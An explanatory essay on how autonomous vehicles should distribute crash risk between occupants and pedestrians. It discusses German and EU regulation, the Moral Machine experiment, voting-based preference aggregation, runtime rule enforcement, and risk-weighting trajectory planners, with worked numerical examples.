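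Autili and colleagues include this problem in their research agenda but do not offer a solution. They ask how a protocol could give people who are only indirectly affected a legitimate part in the negotiation without making the system too slow to use. They also ask how to account for people who cannot or do not take part, such as residents under the flight path of a monitoring drone. In their view, the choice of who takes part, who speaks for them and what they must disclose affects whether the process is fair, whatever the result.

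Pedestrians could carry agents on their phones, but many young children have no phone, and anyone whose battery was flat would be unrepresented. Pedestrians might also have to disclose a pregnancy or a heart condition to every passing car to get the added protection for it.

The car could instead score the pedestrian using what its sensors detect and the occupant's profile. If the occupant gives elderly people a high grade, the car would take more care around them. This needs no phone, but the pedestrian gets only as much protection as the occupant is willing to give, so a selfish occupant's car would offer very little.

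A standing avatar for pedestrians, like those in Jiminy, looks more promising. Liao and colleagues already count people who merely share an environment with a system among its stakeholders. They also observe that people's preferences depend on their role, since as pedestrians they would like cars to sacrifice one passenger to save several people on foot, but they would not buy such a car. An avatar could therefore represent the role rather than the individual, and drivers could help write it, since they are all pedestrians at times. It would have no information about the particular person in the road, but it would be present in every encounter, could not be bullied, and would not depend on the pedestrian having a phone. Somebody would still have to decide what it should demand and when it should give way. If a public authority made those decisions for every car, it would settle much of the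 conflict before any negotiation began.

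## The view that one public rule should bind every system

Traffic law already settles many conflicts in advance. When two drivers reach a junction together, the same right-of-way rule binds both, whatever their reasons for hurrying. Supporters of a common rule want to treat the choice among manoeuvres A, B and C the same way. A public authority would decide how a car must divide risk between its occupant and a pedestrian, and every car would have to comply, whoever owned or built it.

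### Why strangers might need a common rule

The main argument is that a surgeon can ask a patient to accept a risk, but nobody can get consent from everyone a car passes. The nearest substitute is a decision by an authority that answers to both occupants and pedestrians, since both can vote against the lawmakers or challenge the rule in court. A pedestrian has no such power over a stranger's ethics setting or a carmaker's programmers.

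A common rule would also let pedestrians know what to expect from every car. It would end the prisoner's dilemma and the advantage for rich owners that arise when users choose their own rules.

*How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) makes a legal version of the argument. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life and obliges states to take reasonable precautions against deadly dangers they know about. In an ordinary crash, a driver's reflexes largely determine who is hurt, and a court judges the driver afterwards. With self-driving cars, programmers make that choice calmly and in advance, for every car that runs their software. Kirchmair argues that companies and private individuals have no right to make these life-and-death decisions, except in emergencies such as when their own lives are at stake. Manufacturers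 will make the decisions if lawmakers don't regulate them.

This shows that someone with public authority should decide, but not what the rule should be. Lawmakers could in principle order every car to do A.

### The German rules

In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed a 14-member ethics commission led by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (BMVI, 2017), recommends 20 non-binding rules. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. Rule 8 states that a choice between one human life and another cannot be fully standardised. Rule 9 forbids any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids "offsetting" victims, which means sacrificing some people to save others, and says that people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who don't.

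Under Rule 9, programming cars to reduce the total number of injuries may nevertheless be justifiable. The commission reconciled this with the ban on offsetting by comparing it to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers everyone's risk beforehand, when nobody can tell who will be harmed. By the same reasoning, a program that minimises casualties is acceptable if it reduces the risk to every road user equally. The members couldn't agree on what a car should do when several people are in immediate danger and it can save only some of them.

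The equal-reduction condition is hard to meet. Suppose the alternative to B and C is the violent stop from the negotiation example, which gives each person a risk of 5 in a million. C lowers both risks by 2, while B lowers the occupant's by 1 and the pedestrian's by 4, so B fails the test if each encounter counts separately. Over a lifetime, the answer depends on how people travel. Someone who is the occupant in half of their encounters has an average risk of 2.5 in a million under B and 3 under C, but anyone who is the occupant in more than two-thirds of them is safer under C. The vaccination argument therefore supports B for people who both walk and ride, but is weaker for those who nearly always ride.

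The commission also had doubts about letting anyone make such choices in advance. It imagined a car on a hillside road that comes upon children playing. A human driver can choose to go over the cliff or risk killing the children. If a programmer makes that choice, even correctly, the driver loses the freedom to make it, and a state that prescribes the answer may be paternalistic. This objection is strongest when a rule would require someone to die. It is weaker against B, which exposes the occupant to a risk of 4 in a million, because speed limits and seat-belt laws also restrict what drivers may decide.

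Parliament turned part of this advice into law in 2021. Under section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, as Kirchmair translates it, an autonomous vehicle needs an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. The system must give human life the highest priority, and if it can't avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics. Parliament left out the general ban on offsetting. It did require a vehicle to stop in a low-risk state if it could continue only by breaking traffic law, according to the Library of Congress (2021).

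An ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022), added the rule that matters most for an occupant and a pedestrian. If a car can save its occupants' lives only by endangering people outside, it must not treat protecting those people as less important than protecting its occupants. Kirchmair reports that this became known as the "Mercedes rule" because it responded to a Mercedes manager's remark about putting passengers first. The ordinance and the Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*; Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909) are both in force, and Germany last amended both in May 2026.

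### The European, British and UN rules

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is also in force and binds every member state. It sets the conditions for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, and four of its requirements bear on emergencies:

- The system must avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions and minimise risks to the safety of occupants and other road users.
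- If it can't avoid a risk to one human life or another, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics.
- It must not subordinate the protection of human life outside the vehicle to the protection of human life inside.
- It "should" take into account how vulnerable the road users involved are.

The last requirement, to take vulnerability into account, means only that a system must give it some weight, and the regulation doesn't fix how much. Comenius Blog's *Top priority* overstates the requirement when it says that a system must give priority to vulnerable road users.

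The regulation covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and vehicles that park themselves. It therefore applies to a robotaxi that works in one district but not to a private car at Level 2. It also almost never lets a person make the final decision in an emergency. A vehicle with both manual and automated modes may switch between them only when it is stationary, and a remote operator may ask the system to stop but may not drive.

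In March 2026 the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules, mainly to let makers sell unlimited numbers of self-parking cars. Makers could previously register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. The amendment is in force. It leaves all four requirements unchanged but adds a strict duty for self-parking systems, which may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in their path. A car can usually stop at low speeds, so lawmakers can require it to hit nobody and need not rank the people it might hit.

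The United Kingdom has chosen a general safety standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The full approval scheme depends on further regulations, and the government has aimed to have it working in the second half of 2027. The Act does not rank occupants against pedestrians. A fleet could meet an average standard while shifting risk from one group to the other, so the principles would have to address that separately.

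Countries coordinate their vehicle standards through a United Nations body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations. Its Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, so it does not need to settle conflicts between them and vehicle occupants. In January 2026 the forum's working party on automated vehicles approved a much broader draft regulation and sent it to the full forum for a vote. The draft would require makers to present a structured safety case for their driving systems.

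### Applying the EU rule to the three manoeuvres

Suppose the car in the invented encounter is a robotaxi that the EU regulation covers, and that the serious injuries in the table are life-threatening. A gives the occupant a risk of 1 in a million and the pedestrian a risk of 6 in a million. B gives the occupant 4 and the pedestrian 1, and C gives each of them 3.

The regulation appears to exclude A. A car that weighs risks would choose A over B only if it gave extra weight to the occupant's injury, which would put the occupant ahead of the person outside. A also has the highest total risk of the three, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to minimise risks.

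A maker might still try to defend A in two ways. It could program the car always to brake in its lane and never swerve, then argue that the car gives nobody priority, even if this produces A. The regulation doesn't specify whether to judge subordination by a system's design or by its results, so an approval authority would probably have to rely on the duty to minimise risks instead. The maker could also dispute the figures, since a low enough estimate of the pedestrian's risk would make A look impartial. How well a ban on favouring occupants works therefore depends on how well the authority can check the maker's estimates.

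The regulation doesn't make clear whether a system should choose B or C. It forbids a system from ranking people outside the vehicle below those inside, but not the reverse, so it allows B even though B leaves the occupant worse off than the pedestrian. It also doesn't define how to "minimise risks" when lowering one person's risk raises another's. Three possible definitions give different results.

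| What the car minimises | A | B | C | Best manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 7 | 5 | 6 | B |
| Total risk, with the pedestrian's counted twice for vulnerability | 13 | 6 | 9 | B |
| Risk to the worse-off person | 6 | 4 | 3 | C |

The case for B is stronger, because adding up the risks is the more natural reading and the pedestrian is more vulnerable. But an authority could approve one maker's car that performs B and another's that performs C. A pedestrian's risk would then be 1 or 3, depending on which car came along. That gap is smaller than the one between A and B, but the cars would still not all follow one rule.

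Kirchmair finds a similar gap in how the German and EU rules deal with numbers of people. Neither settles whether a car that can't stop should steer away from five people and into one. Kirchmair argues that human drivers can follow general rules but software needs exact ones, so lawmakers will have to put numbers in the law.

### Law, expert judgment and public votes

Lawmakers could get those numbers from experts or from the public. Experts can examine consequences that few voters have time to study, and they can explain their reasoning. Much of the German commission's advice became law within four years. But its members included a director of Daimler, Volkswagen's head of research and the president of Germany's largest motoring club, and nobody from an organisation for pedestrians or cyclists. It also failed to agree on one of the hardest cases. The European Commission later appointed a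 group that published *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020). Kirchmair recounts that this group chose not to prescribe a solution to every dilemma and wanted the public involved.

The largest attempt to find out what the public wants is the Moral Machine, a website that Edmond Awad and colleagues described in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018). Visitors saw an automated car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should kill. The scenarios randomly varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, gender, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This let the researchers estimate how much each factor affected people's choices.

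The site collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, and Kirchmair puts the number of participants at more than two million. Participants most strongly preferred saving humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Their preference for saving pedestrians over passengers was much weaker.

The answers also varied by culture. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for saving the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, which included Japan and Indonesia, and stronger in the Southern cluster, which included much of Latin America. People in countries with greater economic inequality were more inclined to save an executive over a homeless person. These differences make a single worldwide rule harder to justify by citing public opinion, though a national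 or European rule might still be possible.

The experiment had serious defects as a vote. Its participants were volunteers with internet access, and most of those who gave demographic details were young, educated men. The scenarios also made every death certain, so a participant's choice to save five people over one does not show how large a risk they think an occupant should accept to lower a pedestrian's risk by 3 in a million.

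### Turning answers into a vote

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used answers from about 1.3 million Moral Machine participants to build a system that could vote on dilemmas nobody had seen. The method has four steps:

1. Collect each person's choices between pairs of outcomes.
2. Fit a model of that person's preferences to the choices.
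3. Average the models into one.
4. When a new dilemma arises, use the averaged model to choose an outcome.

Each outcome is a list of numbers, x, such as how many children or passengers would die. Each person i has a matching list of weights, βᵢ. The probability that this person prefers outcome x to outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ(βᵢ · (x − y))

The dot means multiplying each difference between the outcomes by its weight and adding the results. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the total into a probability. If the total is zero, the person is equally likely to choose either outcome, and if it is large, the choice is almost certain. The system averages everyone's weights and selects the outcome with the highest weighted score. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, if the averaged model describes the voters, several standard voting rules would select the same outcome. A car could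 therefore store the result of the "vote" as a short list of weights and would not need to consult anyone during an emergency.

Averaging can still overrule a majority. Suppose three voters score manoeuvres A and B only by the risks to the occupant and the pedestrian, and a lower score means less harm. Two of them give each risk a weight of 1, so they score A at 7 and B at 5 and prefer B. The third gives the occupant's risk a weight of 4 and the pedestrian's a weight of 1, scores A at 10 and B at 17, and prefers A. The average weights are 2 and 1, which give A a score of 8 and B a score of 9, so the car performs A although most voters prefer B. In this model, people who answer very consistently get large weights, so a consistent minority can outweigh a less consistent majority. Noothigattu and colleagues found that the averaged model usually matched a direct vote among the individual models,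 so such reversals may be rare.

If the two risks are the only inputs, the averaged weights also work the same way as the linear ethical knob, so they can never select C, even if every voter wants the risk divided equally.

A more common objection is that popular preferences can be discriminatory. Participants in the Moral Machine tended to save people of high status over homeless people and fit people over fat ones, and a system that learned from their answers could learn to do the same. German and EU law forbid this, and they also forbid cars from favouring the young, which was one of the public's strongest preferences.

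Supporters of voting can reply that designers should remove personal characteristics before the system learns anything, so that people vote only on legitimate matters such as the number of people at risk. They can also blame the experiment's design, which never offered equal treatment as an answer. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found in 2020 that most people chose equal treatment when it was an option.

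The reply is good, but removing a characteristic doesn't remove everything that correlates with it. A system that gives less weight to people who cross slowly would disadvantage the old and the disabled without recording anyone's age or health. Someone also has to decide which characteristics to remove, and if people voted on that too, the majority could keep the ones that favour it.

The same problem affects occupants and pedestrians. If most voters drove regularly and voted for their own safety, they would choose A, and people who can't afford a car would be less safe. Public votes are probably best used to choose among options that the law already permits, such as B and C.

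### Enforcing a rule while a system runs

Authorities can enforce a rule before a car goes on sale and check compliance afterwards, but neither step stops a forbidden manoeuvre as it begins. Under the ordinance from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, Germany's motor transport authority must inspect approved vehicles regularly, can demand access to their software, and must withdraw approval if the vehicles stop complying. The EU regulation requires a car to record when an emergency manoeuvre starts and which software version was running, which would help an investigator determine whether the car broke the rule.

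De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built software that can intervene at that point. They tested it on a care robot that helps diabetic patients to exercise and keep to a diet. The robot follows nine social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules, known as SLEEC rules. Each has a default instruction and may have a series of exceptions. One rule applies during training sessions:

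- If the patient is not exercising, show the next exercise after one minute.
- Unless the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case encourage the patient.
- Unless the robot has already encouraged the patient, in which case ask on the screen what the patient wants to do.
- Unless the exercise has caused a physical problem, in which case suspend the session and alert a nurse.

Suppose a patient stops after 6 of 10 repetitions. During monitoring, the software turns the robot's sensor data into true-or-false conditions. Here, the patient is not exercising, has done too few repetitions, has not yet received encouragement from the robot, and shows no sign of a physical problem. During analysis, a separate program compares these conditions with the rule and selects the instruction to encourage the patient. During correction, the software translates that instruction into tasks,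 which the robot carries out instead of what it had planned. The cycle restarts whenever a condition changes.

| Invented situation | Too few repetitions | Already encouraged | Physical problem | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient stops after 6 of 10 | Yes | No | No | Encourages the patient |
| Patient is still resting | Yes | Yes | No | Asks on the screen |
| Patient then reports knee pain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Suspends the session and alerts a nurse |
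| Another patient finishes all 10 with knee pain | No | No | Yes | Shows the next exercise after a minute |

The software considers an exception only if the conditions for all the earlier ones are true, so the patient in the last row, who is in pain but has completed every repetition, gets another exercise instead of a nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and they expect the robot's ordinary programming to deal with severe physical problems. But the example shows how a rule that seems sensible in words can give a bad result when software follows it literally. Four academic experts had reviewed the rules and suggested several improvements.

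The researchers ran 750 tests with randomly chosen conditions, and the software selected the expected instruction every time. This confirms that it follows the rules as written, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so the tests couldn't reveal a bad rule. Intervening took 76.1 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. A car at 50 km/h travels about a metre in the average time, compared with 9 metres during a RobEthiChor negotiation. These times exclude how long real sensors take to recognise a person and how long brakes take to act. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, so much larger sets of rules would slow the software down.

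A similar program in a car could check the planned manoeuvre against the EU rule. If the car planned A, the program would compare the risks, find that A favoured the occupant and require a different manoeuvre. It could not select one until someone had specified whether to minimise the total risk or the risk to the worse-off person. If lawmakers did not specify this, the carmaker's engineers would have to.

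Timing could be another obstacle. De Sanctis and colleagues note that a system must be in a stable state before it can safely change its action. A robot that is about to display an exercise can easily do something else, but a car that has begun to swerve may lose its grip on the road if it suddenly changes course. An enforcement program for cars would therefore need to check a manoeuvre before the car started it.

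Because the rules are separate from the rest of the robot's software, operators can replace them without rebuilding the system. De Sanctis and colleagues see this as a way to adapt a robot to individual users' values. In a car bound by a common rule, the same flexibility would let an owner or maker change the rule after approval. Germany guards against this by requiring official permission for any change to an approved autonomous vehicle before anyone uses the changed vehicle.

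## The view that the system should weigh everyone's risk

The EU regulation excludes some manoeuvres but leaves carmakers to choose among the rest. A fifth view is that the driving system should make that choice by estimating the risk each manoeuvre would impose on each person and using a published formula to compare the manoeuvres. A pedestrian's risk then counts even if the pedestrian has no phone, profile or vote.

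Supporters point out that every manoeuvre distributes risk. A car that passes close to a cyclist leaves more of the danger with the cyclist, while one that swings wide shifts some of it to its own occupants and oncoming traffic. IEAI's *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, an announcement from a research institute in Munich, makes the same point about ordinary decisions such as when to brake and how much distance to keep. Software divides risk even if its designers never thought about it. If the division follows a written formula, a regulator or a cyclists' group can at least find it and object to it.

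### A planner that counts risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned this view into working software. At each time step, their planner generates many possible paths for the car and estimates the risk that each path poses to every road user nearby. It discards paths that fail basic requirements if better ones exist, scores the rest and follows the one with the best score.

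A person's risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and represents the chance that the crash would seriously injure someone. It depends mainly on how abruptly the crash would change a road user's speed:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 · v_A · v_B · cos α)

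H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ · Δv − c_area))

Here m and v are the masses and speeds of road users A and B, and α is the angle between their directions. The constants come from American crash records, with one set for people inside vehicles and another for people without that protection. The formula does not use age, gender or other personal characteristics.

Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian. The pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h, so nearly all the harm falls on the pedestrian. If the harm score is 0.4 and a path has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing this crash, the pedestrian's risk is 4 in a million.

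The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. It may choose a path above this limit only if every alternative is also unacceptable, so it will stay behind a cyclist if overtaking is too dangerous. Normally the cost of a path includes comfort and progress as well as risk, but when no acceptable path exists, only risk counts. The risk cost is

J_risk = w_B · J_B + w_E · J_E + w_M · J_M − w_B · J_R

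where each w is an adjustable weight and the other terms stand for four principles:

- **Lowest total risk (J_B)** is the average of everyone's risk.
- **Equality (J_E)** is the average difference between two people's risks.
- **Protection of the worst-off (J_M)** is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power that reduces its influence.
- **Responsibility (J_R)** is a discount on the risk of people who helped to create the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. Motorists get a small discount in any case, because their vehicles bring most of the danger to the road.

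The printed formula for J_R adds up the discounts without averaging them, unlike J_B. Taken literally, it would reward the car for increasing a person's risk if that person's discount were above one-half in an encounter between two people. Geisslinger and colleagues say they want to prevent this, so the discounts need averaging too.

### The principles applied to A, B and C

The table applies the principles to the invented encounter and to the violent stop from the negotiation example. The column headings give the risks per million, first to the occupant and then to the pedestrian.

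| Principle | A (1 and 6) | B (4 and 1) | C (3 and 3) | Violent stop (5 and 5) | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 5 | B |
| Difference between the two risks | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | C or the stop |
| Risk to the worse-off person | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 | C |
| Average plus difference | 8.5 | 5.5 | 3 | 5 | C |

The third row shows the usual way of protecting the worst-off. The planner's version depends only on how bad an injury could be, not how likely it is. All the manoeuvres in this example risk an equally serious injury, so that principle ranks them equally. Only the average and the difference then affect the choice, so the planner works like the ethical knob with a penalty for unequal risk. With equal weights, it performs C.

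The equality principle has a serious fault because it can favour a path that is worse for everyone. If C were unavailable, a planner with equal weights would prefer the violent stop, at 5, to B, at 5.5, although B is safer for both people. Philosophers call this levelling down. Designers could avoid it by first removing any path that is worse for everyone than another path.

Responsibility can also change the result. Suppose the pedestrian is crossing against a red light. If the car considered only total risk, a discount of more than 40% on the pedestrian's risk would make A the best manoeuvre. Geisslinger and colleagues accept that someone who steps out carelessly differs from someone running for their life, but a car would rarely have enough information to tell them apart. A large discount might also break the EU rule against ranking people outside the vehicle below those inside.

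### Simulation results and later work

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner that ignored risk. Most risks were close to zero, so they examined the 100 highest values for each group of road users.

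The car's risk was about the same under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, but the risk to other people was considerably lower, especially for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still bore more risk than the car's occupants because a crash does more harm to people without a vehicle's protection.

These results suggest that protecting people outside the car need not add much risk for its occupants. The simulated crashes support this less clearly because the ethical and selfish planners did similar total harm to people outside the car, though there were few crashes to compare. The tests used equal weights as an example. They left out responsibility because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

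Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) soon criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. Their criticism, as summarised in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), is that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose one another. B and C are an example. The weights determine which principle prevails, but the planner's design includes no reason for choosing one set of weights over another.

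Tolksdorf and colleagues also object that the planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may have an excellent view of that driver, who cannot see it. They add that the planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each party. This criticism is unfair, because the planner's harm formula gives the lighter party the greater change in speed and treats unprotected people separately.

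Their own planner estimates how predictable the car is to others. They tested it in 683 simulated scenarios at T-junctions, at merges and on a motorway, with three ways of counting risk. The egoistic version counted only the car's risk, the altruistic version counted only other people's, and the collective version averaged the two. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective one raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic version had the worst overall result, because it put the car at much greater risk without consistently making others safer. When other drivers could predict the car well, the collective version drove more assertively, for example by merging into a narrow gap.

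The researchers had to set by hand how uncertain other drivers were about the car, and those drivers never reacted to the car. The settings also make the results weak evidence about pedestrians. In the invented encounter, the collective version would perform B, as the ethical knob does when set to impartial.

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used a similar measure of risk to train software by trial and error. Training rewards the software for driving well and penalises it if its expected total risk to road users exceeds a set limit. Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so the training repeats them more often. In tests on real traffic recordings, the software created less risk than the comparison methods and still drove well. However, its predictions for pedestrians and cyclists started from the paths those people actually took, with some random error added,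 and on a real street it would have to predict those paths. A trained network is also harder to inspect than a formula, which weakens one of the main arguments for this view.

### Ethical Valence Theory

Another approach gives some people's safety priority over others'. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) sets out Ethical Valence Theory, in which everyone near a car has a claim not to be harmed by it. The more severely a collision would injure someone, the stronger their claim. Each person also has a valence, a rank based on whom society finds it acceptable to protect first.

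A moral profile then settles conflicts between claims. A car with the "risk-averse altruist" profile protects the person with the highest valence unless that puts its own passengers at severe risk. A "threshold egoist" car protects its passengers unless that puts someone with a higher valence at severe risk.

Evans and colleagues consider a crash in which a car must hit another car, a young pedestrian or a wall. The pedestrian has the highest valence, and the child and two adults riding in the first car have the lowest. A risk counts as severe if the crash would change a pedestrian's speed by more than 25 km/h, or a vehicle's by more than 28 km/h in a frontal collision.

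| Speed of the car | Altruist profile | Egoist profile |
|---|---|---|
| 54 km/h | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| 27 km/h | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At 54 km/h, an ordinary urban speed, every option puts the passengers or someone outside at severe risk. The altruist car can't protect the pedestrian without exceeding its risk limit for the passengers, so it switches to protecting the passengers instead. The egoist car switches from protecting its passengers to protecting the pedestrian. Someone who chose the altruist profile to protect children would therefore own a car that runs over a child in this situation.

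The theory covered only unavoidable collisions, but its profiles can also be applied to A, B and C, with the pedestrian ranked above the occupant. The result depends on how high a risk must be to count as severe.

| Highest risk that is not severe (per million) | Altruist profile | Egoist profile |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B |
| 3.5 | C | C |
| 5 | B | C |
| 7 | B | A |

With a limit of 2, the altruist car cannot choose B or C, because both exceed the limit for the occupant. It therefore performs A, the most dangerous manoeuvre for the pedestrian. The person who sets the limit has at least as much influence as the person who chooses the profile.

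Valences also raise a legal problem, because the example ranks young people above older ones, which German and EU law forbid. Evans and colleagues recognise this and suggest that a ranking by type of road user, or by vulnerability, might be acceptable.

In a later chapter, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, argue that cars make no moral decisions at all, since they have no understanding of harm or fairness. The people who design them make those decisions. The chapter extends valences to ordinary driving, so that a car slows down or leaves more room near someone with a strong claim. It also offers three rules for unavoidable crashes:

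- **The contractarian rule** minimises the largest expected harm to anyone while keeping everyone else's harm below a danger threshold. The car must still obey traffic law and may not endanger uninvolved people, for example by driving on the pavement. If a risk of 3 is below the threshold, this rule selects C.
- **The utilitarian rule** multiplies each person's expected harm by a weight for their valence and minimises the total. It works like the linear ethical knob, so it can select A or B but never C.
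- **The egalitarian rule** also multiplies each person's harm by a measure of inequality. If that measure is the distance from the average harm, every equal division scores zero. The rule would then select C but could not tell it from the violent stop.

### A supervisor based on human reasons

People on the road care about more than injury. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) presents a supervisor program that also takes into account delay, comfort and obedience to the law. The program monitors a driving system and requests a new path when the car's behaviour no longer fits the reasons of the people concerned. It is meant to put the tracking condition of meaningful human control into practice.

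In their simulation, a car catches up with a slow cyclist on a narrow two-way road. It can overtake only by entering the other lane, which the rules prohibit. The driver wants to arrive quickly, the cyclist wants to be safe and comfortable, and the policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane. Each has a score from 0 to 1, and the supervisor calls for a new path if any score drops below 0.7.

| Person | When the score is 1 | How it falls |
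|---|---|---|
| Driver | The car is more than 12 m from the cyclist, or has spent less than 10 seconds closer than that | e^(−0.2(t − 10)), where t is the number of seconds spent within 12 m |
| Cyclist | The car is more than 8 m away | e^(−0.2(8 − d)), where d is the distance in metres; after 5 seconds within 8 m, multiplied by e^(−0.2(s − 5)), where s is the number of seconds spent that close |
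| Policymaker | The car is on its own side of the centre line | e^(−0.2x), where x is the number of metres over the line |

(The original paper printed the cyclist's distance term with the wrong sign, which a follow-up corrected.)

The driver's formula shows when the alarm should sound. Setting the score equal to 0.7 gives

e^(−0.2(t − 10)) = 0.7

t − 10 = ln(1/0.7) / 0.2 ≈ 1.8 seconds

The supervisor should therefore react about 11.8 seconds after the car comes within 12 metres of the cyclist. Suryana and colleagues report that it reacted 11.5 seconds into the simulation, when the driver's score had fallen below 0.7. The formula gives a score of 0.74 at that point. If the car started more than 12 metres behind the cyclist, the supervisor should have reacted even later. The difference is small and might be due to rounding.

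Once the alarm sounded, the car planned a new path, crossed into the other lane, passed the cyclist and arrived after 18 seconds. Without the supervisor, it stayed behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds. By then the driver's score had fallen almost to zero, and the cyclist's had also fallen, because the car had followed closely for so long. The policymaker's score stayed at 1.

The supervisor saved 17 seconds because the driver's impatience triggered a traffic violation. The alarm signals that someone's score is too low, without favouring the driver, and the path planner then determines the response. In this design, the planner can temporarily reduce the penalty it assigns to prohibited parts of the road. Suryana and colleagues say that their trigger "does not resolve value conflicts" and leave the choice among new paths to later work.

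The scores also have problems. The policymaker's score falls to 0.7 only when the car is about 1.8 metres over the line. On a road with lanes 3.5 metres wide, a car could drive along the middle of the oncoming lane and still score 0.705, which would not trigger the policymaker's alarm. The cyclist's formula is much stricter. At 3 metres the score is at most 0.37, so almost any overtaking on a narrow road would fail. Staying behind the cyclist fails on the driver's score, so there may be no path that satisfies everyone. People in oncoming cars, who could die in a head-on crash, have no score.

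### Adding weights to the scores

In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) added a way to choose among paths. The program averages each person's score over the whole path, multiplies each average by that person's weight and adds the results. They compared four options for a car behind a cyclist travelling at 5 km/h, on a road with a double solid line and no oncoming traffic. The car could overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind.

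With equal weights, the small gap ranked first and staying behind ranked last. Giving the cyclist more weight favoured the large gap, and giving the policymaker more weight favoured staying behind. Small changes in the weights could reverse the choice.

Equal weights select the overtaking path that passes closest to the cyclist. One likely reason is that averaging over time gives little weight to brief danger. Suppose a car passes 1 metre from a cyclist for one second of a 20-second path and is more than 8 metres away for the rest. The cyclist's score is about 0.25 during that second, but the average over the whole path is 0.96. The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues avoids this by using the highest risk reached at any moment.

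The program also multiplies each total by a balance score, which is highest when the weights are equal and zero if anyone's weight is zero. This is meant to stop designers from ignoring anyone. But the score depends only on the weights, so it multiplies all four totals by the same number and, unless it is zero, can't change which path wins. A designer could give the cyclist a tiny weight, and the car would choose the same path as it would without the balance score.

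### Who sets the weights and thresholds

According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, balancing safety, efficiency and ethics is currently mainly the job of the car's designer. Geisslinger and colleagues want the settings to come from a social consensus among all road users, and they plan to study what users prefer. They also accept that countries, cultures or even individuals might want different weights. If individuals could set the weights, the planner would become an ethical knob with more settings to adjust, and selfish choices could bring back the prisoner's dilemma.

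Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reviews a book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, who argue that the public must decide these questions. Surveys might show what the public wants, but Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, warn that facts about what people do or prefer can't by themselves show what is right. For example, dishonesty would not be ethical just because few people were honest. In their view, ethical principles set the conditions that an action must meet, and observation helps establish whether it meets them.

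Suryana and colleagues based the supervisor's time and distance limits, including its 10-second limit, on studies of drivers and cyclists, and they suggest learning thresholds from human data in future. Such data could show when drivers become impatient, but not when impatience justifies crossing a solid line.

Evans and colleagues suggest that designers choose valence weights by agreeing on the right result in each of a set of standard cases, then looking for weights that produce those results. This would make the weights consistent, and the public could debate concrete cases instead of abstract numbers. But people who disagree about A, B and C would disagree about the standard cases too.

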